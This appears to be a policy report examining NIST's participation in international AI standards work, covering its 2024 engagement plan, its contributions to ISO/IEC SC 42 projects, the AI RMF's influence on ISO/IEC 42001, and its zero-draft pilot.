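NIST set no date, budget or measure of success for any of the 21 federal actions. It recommended "periodic" meetings and more resources without saying how often or how much. An agency could meet most of the recommendations by doing slightly more of what it already did. Translating documents is one of the few that an outsider could check, but NIST did not say how many documents or which languages.

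NIST introduced the plan's four outcomes by saying that engagement works best when it aims for "clear, specific, achievable objectives". The plan falls short of this standard because it gives no starting point for judging whether international relationships became stronger, though stronger relationships may well be worth having.

There was also no baseline for work already under way. Under one action, agencies are to share their priorities through the AI Standards Coordination Working Group, which NIST was already using for that purpose while the plan was still a draft. The amendment to the terminology standard had also started. Progress on either after July 2024 would not show that the plan had worked.

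The results of NIST's 2019 plan were a little easier to check. In it, NIST recommended that a White House subcommittee name a coordinator for AI standards across the government, and NIST now describes itself as the federal AI standards coordinator.

Biden's order asked for a plan with "lines of effort" but not a budget, and NIST has no power to spend other agencies' money. NIST may have meant to put the details in a second document. On its publication page for the July edition, it promised an implementation plan describing what it and other agencies would do over the next 180 days.

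### What happened after the order was revoked

The 180 days ended on 22 January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, the day he took office, which removed the duty to report.

Neither the report to the President nor the implementation plan appears to be public, so outsiders have no official account of which actions agencies took in the plan's first six months. The Department of Commerce may have delivered the report privately before Trump took office, since the order did not require anyone to publish it.

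Congress asked for a report on the progress agencies had made under the 2019 plan. NIST delivered it on 1 March 2022 and later made it public. The 2024 plan's only reporting requirement, by contrast, was in an executive order, which a new president could revoke without Congress.

The plan itself survived. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed another order calling for a review of actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* notes that the fact sheet for this order cited a NIST plan to strengthen engagement in AI standards. That was probably the 2019 plan, which Trump had commissioned, so the citation is weak evidence of support for the 2024 one.

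NIST then published a new edition of the 2024 plan in April 2025 and described the changes as "minor editorial updates". The new abstract no longer mentions Executive Order 14110 or promises an implementation plan, and the edition lists three authors instead of four, omitting Elham Tabassi. The abstract still describes the 2023 and 2024 consultations, and the keywords still include "diverse multistakeholder engagement".

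#### The AI Action Plan

The White House changed policy on 23 July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. NIST counts 31 that it has to lead and 15 more that it has to support.

The White House's AI Action Plan discusses international standards bodies under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It tells the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). According to The Diplomat (2025), the White House accused some international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It listed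 bodies including the UN, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, and ended the list with "and others", but did not name ISO or IEC.

Both plans rely on the State and Commerce departments for diplomacy and treat standards bodies as places where governments compete. NIST had already written in 2024 that governments with more control over their standards systems could use them for geopolitical influence.

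The aims differ, however. The White House wants to drive the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world, whereas NIST's 2024 plan argued that standards spread more easily when nobody thinks they favour a particular country. The two aims are compatible if American experts win support for good technical proposals in SC 42, but harder to reconcile if other delegations start to see those proposals as part of a campaign for American influence, since a text needs votes from many countries.

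ANSI also quotes a recommendation that NIST lead work in areas such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to speed up "national standards for AI systems", whereas the 2024 plan preferred international standards where applicable. CAISI, the renamed safety institute, has a role in two other standards recommendations, on secure data centres and incident response, but the sentence about international bodies names only the two departments, not CAISI.

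#### The same tiers in 2026

In slides from March 2026, NIST kept the three tiers from 2024, and the topics shown were in the same tiers as before, including energy use in the second. In 2024 NIST had justified work on energy use partly by environmental concerns. The Action Plan has since told NIST to remove references to climate change from the AI RMF, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

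The language around the tiers did change. The NIST slides list "combats adversaries' growing influence" as one purpose of American leadership in standards, whereas in 2024 NIST had stressed neutrality. The ranking itself had not changed in 20 months, even though AI had advanced quickly and NIST had said that the ranking might need reassessment. NIST may have reassessed it and reached the same conclusions, but the slides show no sign of that.

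Some later work follows the plan's priorities. NIST prepares preliminary texts for standards bodies, called zero drafts, and the first four topics it offered for them all correspond to topics in the plan's top tier. The plan also called for research into whether AI standards achieve their purpose, and Lane's 2026 report for NIST addresses that question and cites the plan. NIST might have chosen the same subjects without the plan, since its own experts were responsible for both the ranking and the projects.

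## What do NIST's experts do in SC 42?

NIST's experts comment on SC 42's drafts, argue in its working groups for changes to them and, in one project, edit the text. In March 2026 NIST listed 15 projects or series that it contributes to, with at least one in each of the committee's five working groups. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) leads this work. CAISI, the former safety institute, is also tasked with standards work, but what it has published so far is outside SC 42.

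### How a NIST view reaches the committee

Before ITL settles NIST's position on a draft, it can hear from other agencies in a federal working group that meets at least three times a year. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter* lists NIST as the group's secretariat. (The group used to have "AI" in its name. NIST updated the charter in November 2026 and now writes "super intelligence" in many places where it used to write "AI".) The charter calls for coordination only "where possible and practical", so agencies can still disagree with each other.

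NIST then has to persuade INCITS/AI, the US mirror committee for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. INCITS's *AI* lists four officers in about 2025, all from companies (CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft). Participants have included IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Lockheed Martin and John Deere. The National Security Agency and the departments of State and Homeland Security have also had their own places on the committee. Israni (2022), whom INCITS lists as the committee's chair, named NIST among several federal agencies active in SC 42.

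Suppose NIST thinks that a metric in a draft gives misleading results when one class of data is rare. Its staff would propose new wording to INCITS/AI, where a company that already uses the metric might object. If the committee sides with NIST, ANSI submits the change as an American comment and votes accordingly. If the committee doesn't, a NIST scientist in the SC 42 working group can still raise the problem, but without a national comment to support the point.

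### The projects on NIST's list

Fourteen of the 15 entries belong to SC 42 or to groups it runs jointly with other committees. The other belongs to SC 27, the ISO and IEC committee for information security.

| Group | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1, foundational standards | ISO/IEC 22989 amendment | Adds generative AI to the terminology standard |
| | ISO/IEC 42102 | Describes the methods and capabilities of AI systems |
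| | ISO/IEC 42003 | Helps organisations apply ISO/IEC 42001 |
| | ISO/IEC 25870 | Sets out the data to include in an AI incident report |
| WG 2, data | ISO/IEC 42103 | Surveys synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | ISO/IEC 25058 | Covers the quality of AI systems, as part of a wider series on software quality |
| | ISO/IEC 25570 | Covers how to assess reliability |
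| | ISO/IEC 25568 | Addresses risks in generative AI |
| WG 4, use cases | ISO/IEC 25589 | Gives a framework for teams of people and machines |
| WG 5, computational approaches | ISO/IEC 4213 | Defines performance metrics for common machine-learning tasks |
| Joint group on testing | ISO/IEC 42119 series | Covers the testing of AI, with two parts on red teaming |
| Joint group on language processing | ISO/IEC 23281 | Surveys language-processing tasks |
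| | ISO/IEC 23282 | Defines metrics for those tasks |
| Joint group on conformity assessment | ISO/IEC 42007 | Covers schemes for checking whether AI meets a standard |
| SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27090 | Covers the security of AI systems |

The projects are at different stages. SC 42 had published a version of ISO/IEC 25058 by June 2024. The overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2, went into publication in August 2025, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. The terminology amendment was out as a draft in 2025. By June 2026, the new edition of ISO/IEC 4213 had reached the enquiry stage, while the incident-reporting standard and a specification on red teaming were still working drafts.

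At least 5 of the 15 entries, or a third, are about measurement or testing (25058, 25570, 4213, 23282 and the 42119 series). Among all SC 42 projects in June 2024, the share was roughly one in six, even on the broader count. NIST may be assigning its experts to projects where a measurement institute can contribute most, but the committee may also have started more measurement projects since then.

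ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 are not on the list. Both were finished years before NIST drew it up, so their absence doesn't show that NIST had no part in developing them.

### What "contributing" establishes

NIST does not define a contribution, so the word could cover a scientist who rewrote half a chapter or one who attended the calls and sent in two comments. As evidence, an entry on the list ranks slightly above membership, because somebody at NIST apparently did something. It ranks below a recorded comment, because outsiders cannot see what NIST asked for or whether the committee agreed.

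The list could also understate NIST's effect. In the same slides, NIST invites Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". If NIST's experts persuade a working group to drop a bad test method, that may be their most useful contribution to the standard, but the published text would not show it.

For most of the projects, the list is good evidence that NIST takes part widely, but it gives little support for attributing any given sentence to NIST.

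### ISO/IEC 25870, the standard NIST edits

Much more of the history of the incident-reporting standard is public.

The text began outside SC 42, in an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. The group started work on a common format for incident reports in 2023. It had more than 60 experts, and its co-chairs were NIST, the European Commission and the Jozef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research institute. The 44 GPAI countries approved the result by consensus, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the British notice of the proposal. Supporters argued that countries were beginning to require incident reports and that incompatible national formats would be hard to reconcile later.

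The OECD presented this framework to SC 42 in spring 2025 and asked the committee to make it an international standard. The project began that July. Garris's slides from May 2026, *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, describe a working draft with 36 data elements, or separate pieces of information that a report should contain, up from 29 in the OECD framework. The draft sorted them into administrative information, the incident, the AI system, the analysis and everything else. The incident section, which describes the harm, was the largest.

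The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", so it includes near misses. It does not specify who must report, when or to whom, so that governments can decide. The drafters also compared the data elements with existing schemes, including the US system for reporting problems with medical products, the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. The standard is meant to add details that other schemes may lack about the AI system and the harm.

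Garris gives October 2027 as the target date, with all the ballots still to come.

#### Whose work is it?

The GPAI group and the OECD deserve most of the credit for the starting text. NIST and two European institutions helped lead the group, and the public account does not separate their contributions. Once the standard is published, it should be easy to compare with the GPAI framework, because the framework is public and the drafters are trying to stay compatible with it. A close match would show that the group's work reached the standard, with NIST as one of several contributors.

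Michael Garris's own contribution as editor is harder to identify. The draft has an ISO structure, seven more data elements than the OECD version, and a new framing based on SC 42's standards for risk management, management systems and impact assessment. He presumably wrote much of this, but the working group had to accept it and may have asked for it.

Even the editor's affiliation is unclear. Garris's slides give a NIST email address, but NIST's programme for the same event lists Garris as an adviser at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Garris may work on NIST's behalf from MITRE. If so, the role belongs to both organisations, and it is reasonable for NIST to count the editorship as its own.

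### How ITL and CAISI divide the work

In its March 2026 slides, NIST lists leadership in technical standards under ITL. On the same slide, it lists mostly testing work under CAISI: evaluating American and foreign models, arranging early access to unreleased ones, and developing good practice for AI security.

CAISI has standards tasks, but in a supporting role. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to work with ITL and other parts of NIST to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards", according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The current version of the task, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards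 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to "NIST staff" instead of ITL. Another task is to work with those staff to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. This is hard to achieve in SC 42 because the United States has only one of about 39 votes.

Since 2025, the centre has mainly produced evaluations and guidance. One evaluation is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre. The questions test how much a model helps a user with chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale has tested about 30 leading models with them. FedScoop reports that Scale wants to keep the questions out of the models' training data. This makes DualChem hard to include in a standard, because everyone who wants to follow a standard must be able to read it. A committee could still standardise the method for building such a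 test.

In November 2026 the centre issued a draft NIST guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. The guideline may be useful to SC 42's testing experts, but it is NIST guidance, not a draft standard.

ITL and CAISI work together most closely on AI incidents. Both were intended to use the findings of a NIST workshop in May 2026, where more than 400 people took part and Garris presented ISO/IEC 25870. NIST's opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, announced two joint projects, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on harm from misuse or malfunction. The follow-up plans in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) are mainly for NIST's own guidelines and resources. SC 42 is writing the reporting format, while ITL and CAISI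 work on what organisations should do when something goes wrong.

#### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's most direct move into standards was an initiative on AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own), announced on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

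Identity matters because an agent may act for somebody else. A shop that receives an order from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person allowed the purchase. ITL addressed this problem in a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, and CAISI asked the public for information about agent security. The work was continuing in October, when Harold Booth of NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

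NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) commits NIST to involving more people in international standards bodies and looking for gaps that voluntary guidelines could help fill. It does not mention SC 42 or any SC 42 project, and none of the 15 entries on NIST's March list has agents as its stated subject. Craig Schlenoff of NIST said in a 2026 keynote that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

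NIST has good reason to start its work on AI agents outside SC 42, because the protocols that connect agents to other software often come from open-source projects, which can change them much faster than ISO can. CAISI staff may still be helping SC 42 through ITL or INCITS/AI without any public record, but the publicly visible work on agents consists of papers, consultations and research.

### The big-data precedent

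Before SC 42 existed, NIST ran a project on big data, meaning datasets too large or varied for ordinary tools, alongside an international project on the same subject. One NIST employee helped lead both.

In June 2013 NIST set up a public working group on big data. Wo Chang, a digital data adviser at ITL, was one of its three chairs. That November JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, created a study group on the same subject and made Chang its convenor. A year later JTC 1 replaced the study group with a working group, WG 9, again under Chang, according to JTC 1's *WG 9 Big Data* (2017). WG 9 worked on a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 20546, and on the five-part ISO/IEC 20547 series, which covers how to describe the design of a big-data system. JTC 1 moved most of this work to SC 42 in 2017 and disbanded WG 9. Chang then convened SC 42's own working group on big data, WG 2, according to a NIST biography.

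NIST's public group produced the Big Data Interoperability Framework, nine volumes that NIST says were written with more than 800 experts. The framework and the ISO/IEC series overlap in subject, and each includes a "standards roadmap". These similarities suggest, but do not establish, that the ISO/IEC series came from NIST's framework.

The published record only partly supports that. JTC 1's account of WG 9 names no NIST document as a base text. Chang's position as convenor shows that NIST was closely involved for a long time, but a convenor does not choose the content. The second part of the series, a technical report of use cases, provides better evidence. Its contents list includes a case about NIST's Information Access Division and its work on measuring analytic technology (ISO/IEC, 2018). NIST very probably supplied that material, either directly or through its public group.

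According to JCC, a consultancy, NIST also drew on ISO and IEC work, putting parts of a document from SC 32, their committee for data management, into its big-data roadmap. Some similarities between the NIST and ISO/IEC texts could therefore have come from ISO and IEC.

Comparing the two collections of use cases would show how much more NIST supplied. But the use cases appear only in a technical report, whereas the reference architecture in Part 3 is a full International Standard. A documented NIST source for the text of Part 3 would therefore be a much stronger precedent than even a complete match between the use cases.

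## Did NIST's AI Risk Management Framework shape ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894?

The public record shows a small influence on ISO/IEC 42001 and none on ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the AI RMF once, in a note about the roles an organisation can have, and one list in that note closely matches one of NIST's. ISO/IEC 23894 was already a final draft when NIST published AI RMF 1.0. NIST's borrowing from ISO is much better documented, since NIST credits at least seven ISO texts for wording in the AI RMF.

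NIST wanted international standards to incorporate its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). In spring 2024 it wrote on its website that this would make the framework more valuable to the organisations using it. NIST also planned to keep aligning the framework with existing standards, so a similarity between the two could have resulted from influence in either direction.

### What the three documents ask an organisation to do

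The AI RMF lists 72 outcomes under four functions. **Govern** covers the policies, responsibilities and culture an organisation needs for managing risk. **Map** covers context, such as what a system is for and whom it could affect. **Measure** covers testing the system and tracking its risks. **Manage** covers deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead with the system. Organisations can choose the outcomes that suit them, as NIST does not intend them as a checklist.

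ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. Users set the scope and decide how they will judge risks. They then identify what is at stake, where the risks come from, what could happen, which controls already exist and what the consequences would be. Finally, they estimate how serious and likely the consequences are, choose a response, monitor it and keep records.

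ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three documents that an auditor can certify an organisation against. Its Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk. An organisation selects controls after assessing its risks and must justify the ones it leaves out. ISO and IEC refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing the risks.

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. Under Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF, the bank would evaluate the system for fairness and bias and document the results. Using ISO/IEC 23894, it would identify the consequences of wrongly refusing a loan and assess how likely they are. Under control A.8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, it would give applicants and others a way to report harmful effects, and an auditor could ask to see it.

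### Which text came first?

| Date | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | | Project approved | |
| August 2020 | | | Project registered |
| September 2021 | | | At committee draft stage |
| March 2022 | First full draft | | |
| August 2022 | Second draft | | |
| November 2022 | | | Enquiry draft |
| January 2023 | Version 1.0 | At final draft stage | UK comments close |
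| February 2023 | | Published | |
| October 2023 | | | Final vote opens |
| December 2023 | | | Published |

AI RMF 1.0 came too late to affect the substance of ISO/IEC 23894. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), issued the same day as the framework, already describes the standard as a final draft. ISO and IEC published the standard a month later, according to Enterprise AI World's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Overview*.

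NIST's two drafts from 2022 are harder to rule out as influences. Experts in SC 42 could have read them, and NIST's own staff could have argued for the same ideas in the committee. There is no known public evidence of either. The bibliography of ISO/IEC 23894 would show whether SC 42 cited a NIST draft, but it is part of the text that ISO sells. The standard's overall structure follows ISO 31000, whose current edition dates from 2018, before NIST's drafts.

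NIST had more opportunity to shape ISO/IEC 42001. Both drafts of the AI RMF came out between the committee draft and the enquiry draft of the ISO standard. Version 1.0 followed while the working group could still change the text in response to comments on the enquiry draft.

By then, however, much of ISO/IEC 42001 was fixed. Its main clauses follow a template that sets the clause numbers, titles and core definitions for all ISO management system standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. The template defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", whereas NIST defines it as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST's ideas were more likely to get into the parts specific to AI, such as the controls, the guidance on applying them and the notes.

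### The one citation in ISO/IEC 42001

The bibliography of ISO/IEC 42001 has 29 entries. All but two are ISO or IEC documents, and the last is AI RMF 1.0, with NIST misnamed as the "National Institute of Technology". The entry's access date is 17 April 2023, more than three months after the UK deadline for comments on the enquiry draft, so somebody added or updated the entry late in the drafting. A country may have asked for it in its comments, but those are not public.

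The citation is in a note in clause 4.1, which requires an organisation to determine its roles in relation to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The note lists possible roles, then refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989 for a detailed description of them and to the AI RMF for how they relate to a system's life cycle.

One part of the note looks as if it came from NIST. Under "AI producers", it lists ten roles, and these correspond one for one to ten groups of tasks in Appendix A of the AI RMF:

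| AI RMF, Appendix A | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 4.1 |
|---|---|
| AI design | AI designers |
| AI development | AI developers |
| AI deployment | AI deployers |
| Operation and monitoring | AI operators |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | AI testers and evaluators |
| Human factors | AI human factor professionals |
| Domain expert | Domain experts |
| AI impact assessment | AI impact assessors |
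| Procurement | Procurers |
| Governance and oversight | AI governance and oversight professionals |

The last five are in the same order in both documents. The list also places procurers among the producers, which is odd because procurement in the AI RMF means acquiring AI from somebody else. This would make sense if an expert had put NIST's list under an existing SC 42 heading. Some of the roles may come from ISO/IEC 22989, which the note also cites, but the AI RMF is the most likely source of the list because the note cites it and the roles match in content and order.

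The effect on users is small because notes in ISO standards do not contain requirements. An auditor would check that an organisation had determined its roles but would not require it to use these ten. The citation also does not show who proposed the list.

### What NIST took from ISO

The AI RMF credits seven ISO and ISO/IEC texts. It quotes ISO 31000 for the meaning of risk management, ISO Guide 73 for residual risk (the risk that remains after treatment) and ISO 9000 for validation. Its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. It also credits ISO 26000 for social responsibility and SC 42's report on ethics, ISO/IEC TR 24368, for sustainability and professional responsibility. Part of its definition of an AI system comes from ISO/IEC 22989.

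These shared sources can make NIST look more influential than it was. ISO/IEC 42001 describes safety as the expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The AI RMF, published eleven months earlier, has almost the same wording, but NIST was quoting ISO/IEC TS 5723, which SC 42 could easily have used directly.

### Have later standards used the AI RMF?

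In slides from March 2026, NIST says that the AI RMF "has been explicitly referenced in standards" but does not name the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is certainly one, and the plural implies at least one more.

The AI RMF may plausibly have influenced ISO/IEC 42005, which covers assessing the impact of AI systems. SC 42 agreed to vote on the proposal for that standard only after NIST had published the first draft of the AI RMF, so the experts could have consulted the framework for most of the work. NIST's roadmap for the framework also named the project as one to align with. However, no known public evidence shows that any text in ISO/IEC 42005 came from the AI RMF. Similarities between them could also have come through ISO/IEC 42001, which already required organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems on individuals and society.

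NIST's experts may have drawn on the AI RMF or its later companion for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, when they contributed to the generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989. But no known public record shows that any of the amendment's wording came from either document.

### What the crosswalks show

A crosswalk helps an organisation that already follows one document to see how much of another it has covered. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, Microsoft provided the crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS/AI provided those for ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 23894. NIST wrote only the first crosswalk for 23894, which INCITS/AI later replaced. NIST staff check that a submission describes the AI RMF accurately, but listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document.

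Four rows from the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's website show how much the matches vary:

| AI RMF outcome | Matched part of ISO/IEC 42001 | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerances | 6.1.1: set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones | Close |
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | B.5.4 and B.5.5: assess effects on individuals and society | Partial, since fairness is only one of the effects to consider |
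| Govern 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems | B.4.2 to B.4.6: document the data, tools, computing and people that a system needs | Loose, since an organisation could do this for one system without listing the others |
| Govern 1.7: retire AI systems safely | B.6.2.6: operate and monitor systems | Very loose, since this guidance does not mention retirement |

The closest of the four matches is on risk tolerance, but both documents probably took the idea from older ISO texts, so it is not evidence that NIST influenced the standard. NIST adapted its account of risk tolerance from ISO Guide 73, and setting risk criteria is a normal step in ISO's approach to risk management.

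A crosswalk can't show whether SC 42 copied NIST, NIST copied SC 42, or neither saw the other's work, because documents on the same subject tend to cover the same ground. People also usually make a crosswalk when both texts are nearly finished. INCITS held a workshop with NIST on the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on 28 September 2023, according to its agenda (INCITS, 2023), eight days before the final vote on the standard opened. The crosswalk refers to the final draft.

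Gaps in a crosswalk are a little more informative, because a standard based closely on the AI RMF should have few of them. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025), 8 of the AI RMF's 19 categories have no match, including all four under Manage. This is partly because ISO/IEC 42005 has a narrower subject, assessing impacts, while Manage is about acting on what an assessment finds. The gaps are evidence against wholesale copying, but SC 42 could still have borrowed individual passages.

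ISO/IEC 5339, which gives guidance on AI applications, has its own list of characteristics of trustworthy AI. According to a crosswalk on NIST's website, that list has no counterpart for NIST's "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", and the AI RMF has none for the standard's "controllability" and "predictability".

Gaps in a crosswalk also depend on the judgement of whoever makes it. The ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk, which NIST (2025) published for INCITS/AI, matches "Establishing communication and consultation" to Govern but lists a later clause, "Communication and consultation", as having no match in the AI RMF, though another reader might well have matched both.

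#### Why NIST preferred shared standards

NIST's preference for shared standards in its 2024 plan is understandable, because a crosswalk is quick to make but leaves organisations with two documents that use different terms and may have slightly different requirements. The number of crosswalks also grows quickly, from 10 to link every pair among five frameworks to 45 among ten. Whenever somebody revises a framework, all of its crosswalks need checking.

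The AI RMF is now going through such a revision. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST has to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the updated online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). One of the 19 categories, Govern 3, is about diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce, so the rows that depend on it will probably have to change. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and its guidance lists misinformation as a possible harm to society.

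A shared standard would avoid much of this upkeep, but the countries would have to agree on its contents, which can take years. If they disagree about whether a subject such as climate change belongs in an AI standard, a crosswalk may be the best they can get.

### Did NIST's research on bias and security reach the standards?

NIST has also published research that standards committees could have used. Its Special Publication 1270 is called *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. It divides bias into three kinds:

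- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions and society, and can be present in an organisation's normal practices.
- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the population.
- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people interpret a system's output or think about its purpose.

SC 42's main report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, came out in 2021, according to *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025). NIST released its guidance on bias in March 2022, so the finished guidance cannot have shaped the ISO/IEC report. NIST's researchers could have brought the same ideas to SC 42 earlier, but there is no known public record that they did.

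SP 1270 could still have influenced later standards. It clearly influenced the AI RMF, which uses the same three kinds of bias and cites SP 1270 for more detail. ISO/IEC 42001, published 21 months after SP 1270, refers to ISO/IEC TR 24027 instead and does not list SP 1270 in its bibliography. SC 42 usually cites its own documents where it can, so the omission doesn't show that the experts had rejected NIST's approach or were unaware of it.

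NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, is a more promising case. It classifies attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. NIST also contributes to ISO/IEC 27090, on the security of AI systems, so its experts could propose material from the taxonomy for that standard.

Shared vocabulary would not be enough to show that NIST influenced the ISO/IEC standards. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF both mention data poisoning, for example, but the term is common among security researchers. Better evidence would be a citation of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, in ISO/IEC 27090, or a distinctive set of categories that appears in both. NIST's slides do not connect the two documents, and there is no known public record of NIST submitting the taxonomy to the committee.

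## Can NIST speed up a standard by writing the first draft?

NIST has not yet shown that it can speed up a standard by writing the first draft. It launched a pilot project, AI Standards Zero Drafts, in March 2025 to test this by giving standards bodies a well-developed text to start from. More than 20 months later, one of the project's two documents has reached a public draft, and the other was still an outline in August 2026. NIST has not announced submitting either to a standards body.

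### How the pilot works

People who advised NIST on AI standards kept raising two problems. AI changes quickly while standards take years, and many of the people whose expertise a good AI standard needs don't usually take part in writing one. NIST considers the problems especially hard to solve together. (More participants usually means more disagreements to settle.) Its solution is to collect the wider range of views before the formal process starts:

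1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones to take on and how broad each should be.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each chosen topic.
3. It uses the comments to write a public draft.
4. It revises the draft after more comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

Anyone can comment by email, and outside organisations can hold listening sessions for NIST. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI Standards and Guidelines Group, lists the federal working group on AI standards and NIST's AI consortium as further sources of input. NIST still decides what goes into the text and describes zero drafts as its own proposals.

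NIST first offered four topics:

- documentation of AI systems and data
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV)
- concepts and terms for the structure of AI systems, such as the layers of technology beneath an application
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarking.

NIST chose documentation and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) after asking for views, and adjusted their scope to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. It may return to the other two topics if it extends the pilot.

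### The outline on testing

NIST published the TEVV outline in July 2025. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes a general framework for choosing suitable ways to evaluate an AI system. NIST did not plan to prescribe methods or technical details because it thought the field was moving too fast.

The standard would therefore do little about the shortage of measurement standards, because an organisation using it would still need another document that specifies which metric to use or how to run a test.

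| Part | Planned content |
|---|---|
| Clauses 1 and 2 | Scope, and references to existing ISO documents |
| Clause 3 | Definitions, including validity and reliability |
| Clause 4 | How the TEVV concepts relate, what each activity needs and where it falls short |
| Clause 5 | The objectives, processes, budget and support an organisation needs |
| Appendix 1 | Worked examples |
| Appendix 2 | A catalogue of current methods, with their strengths and weaknesses |

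NIST treats evaluation as the broadest of the four concepts. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one method of evaluation.

Suppose an insurer orders a chatbot that must answer questions about claims within two seconds. Checking the chatbot's speed against the order is verification. Checking that it meets the insurer's needs in practice is validation, which requires knowledge of the insurer's business that the supplier may not have. Scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions is testing. Interviewing customers could also be part of the evaluation but wouldn't count as testing.

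Much of Clause 4 would describe the limits of evaluation. Evaluators generally cannot prove mathematically that a large model will behave as specified, so many of their findings are probabilities. They also cannot always predict how a system will behave by checking its parts separately, because the parts affect one another and people may use the system in unexpected ways. A sound result can also go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.

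NIST wanted evaluators to report what they could not measure, how uncertain their results were and why they chose their methods. It also warned against defining the object of an evaluation too narrowly. For instance, an organisation that checks only a model's security would miss weaknesses in the infrastructure around it.

#### How the outline fits with ISO/IEC standards

NIST based the structure partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and partly on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which covers general concepts of software testing. It took its accounts of verification and validation from ISO 9000 and based its account of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which covers conformity assessment.

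Users would start with the framework to work out what they needed to know about a system, then turn to the more specific ISO/IEC standards on AI testing for help with particular tests. NIST had not settled how well this would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance and asked reviewers about it. SC 42's overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2, went into publication a month after the outline came out. Other countries may reasonably ask why they need a second general document.

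NIST collected comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 but had not published a full draft by August 2026. In May 2026 it announced a task group for the TEVV zero draft within its reorganised AI consortium. According to NIST's FAQ, the consortium's activities were due to resume "in earnest" in August.

That month NIST also released a draft on the same subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It is a separate publication, numbered AI 200-2, and its release does not mean that the zero draft has moved forward.

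### The draft on documentation

Developers have many guidelines and templates for describing their data and models, but these are not very consistent with one another. A shared format would make models easier to compare and would help organisations that lack the resources to design their own. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), an extended outline published that September, was meant to provide one for documents that developers release to the public.

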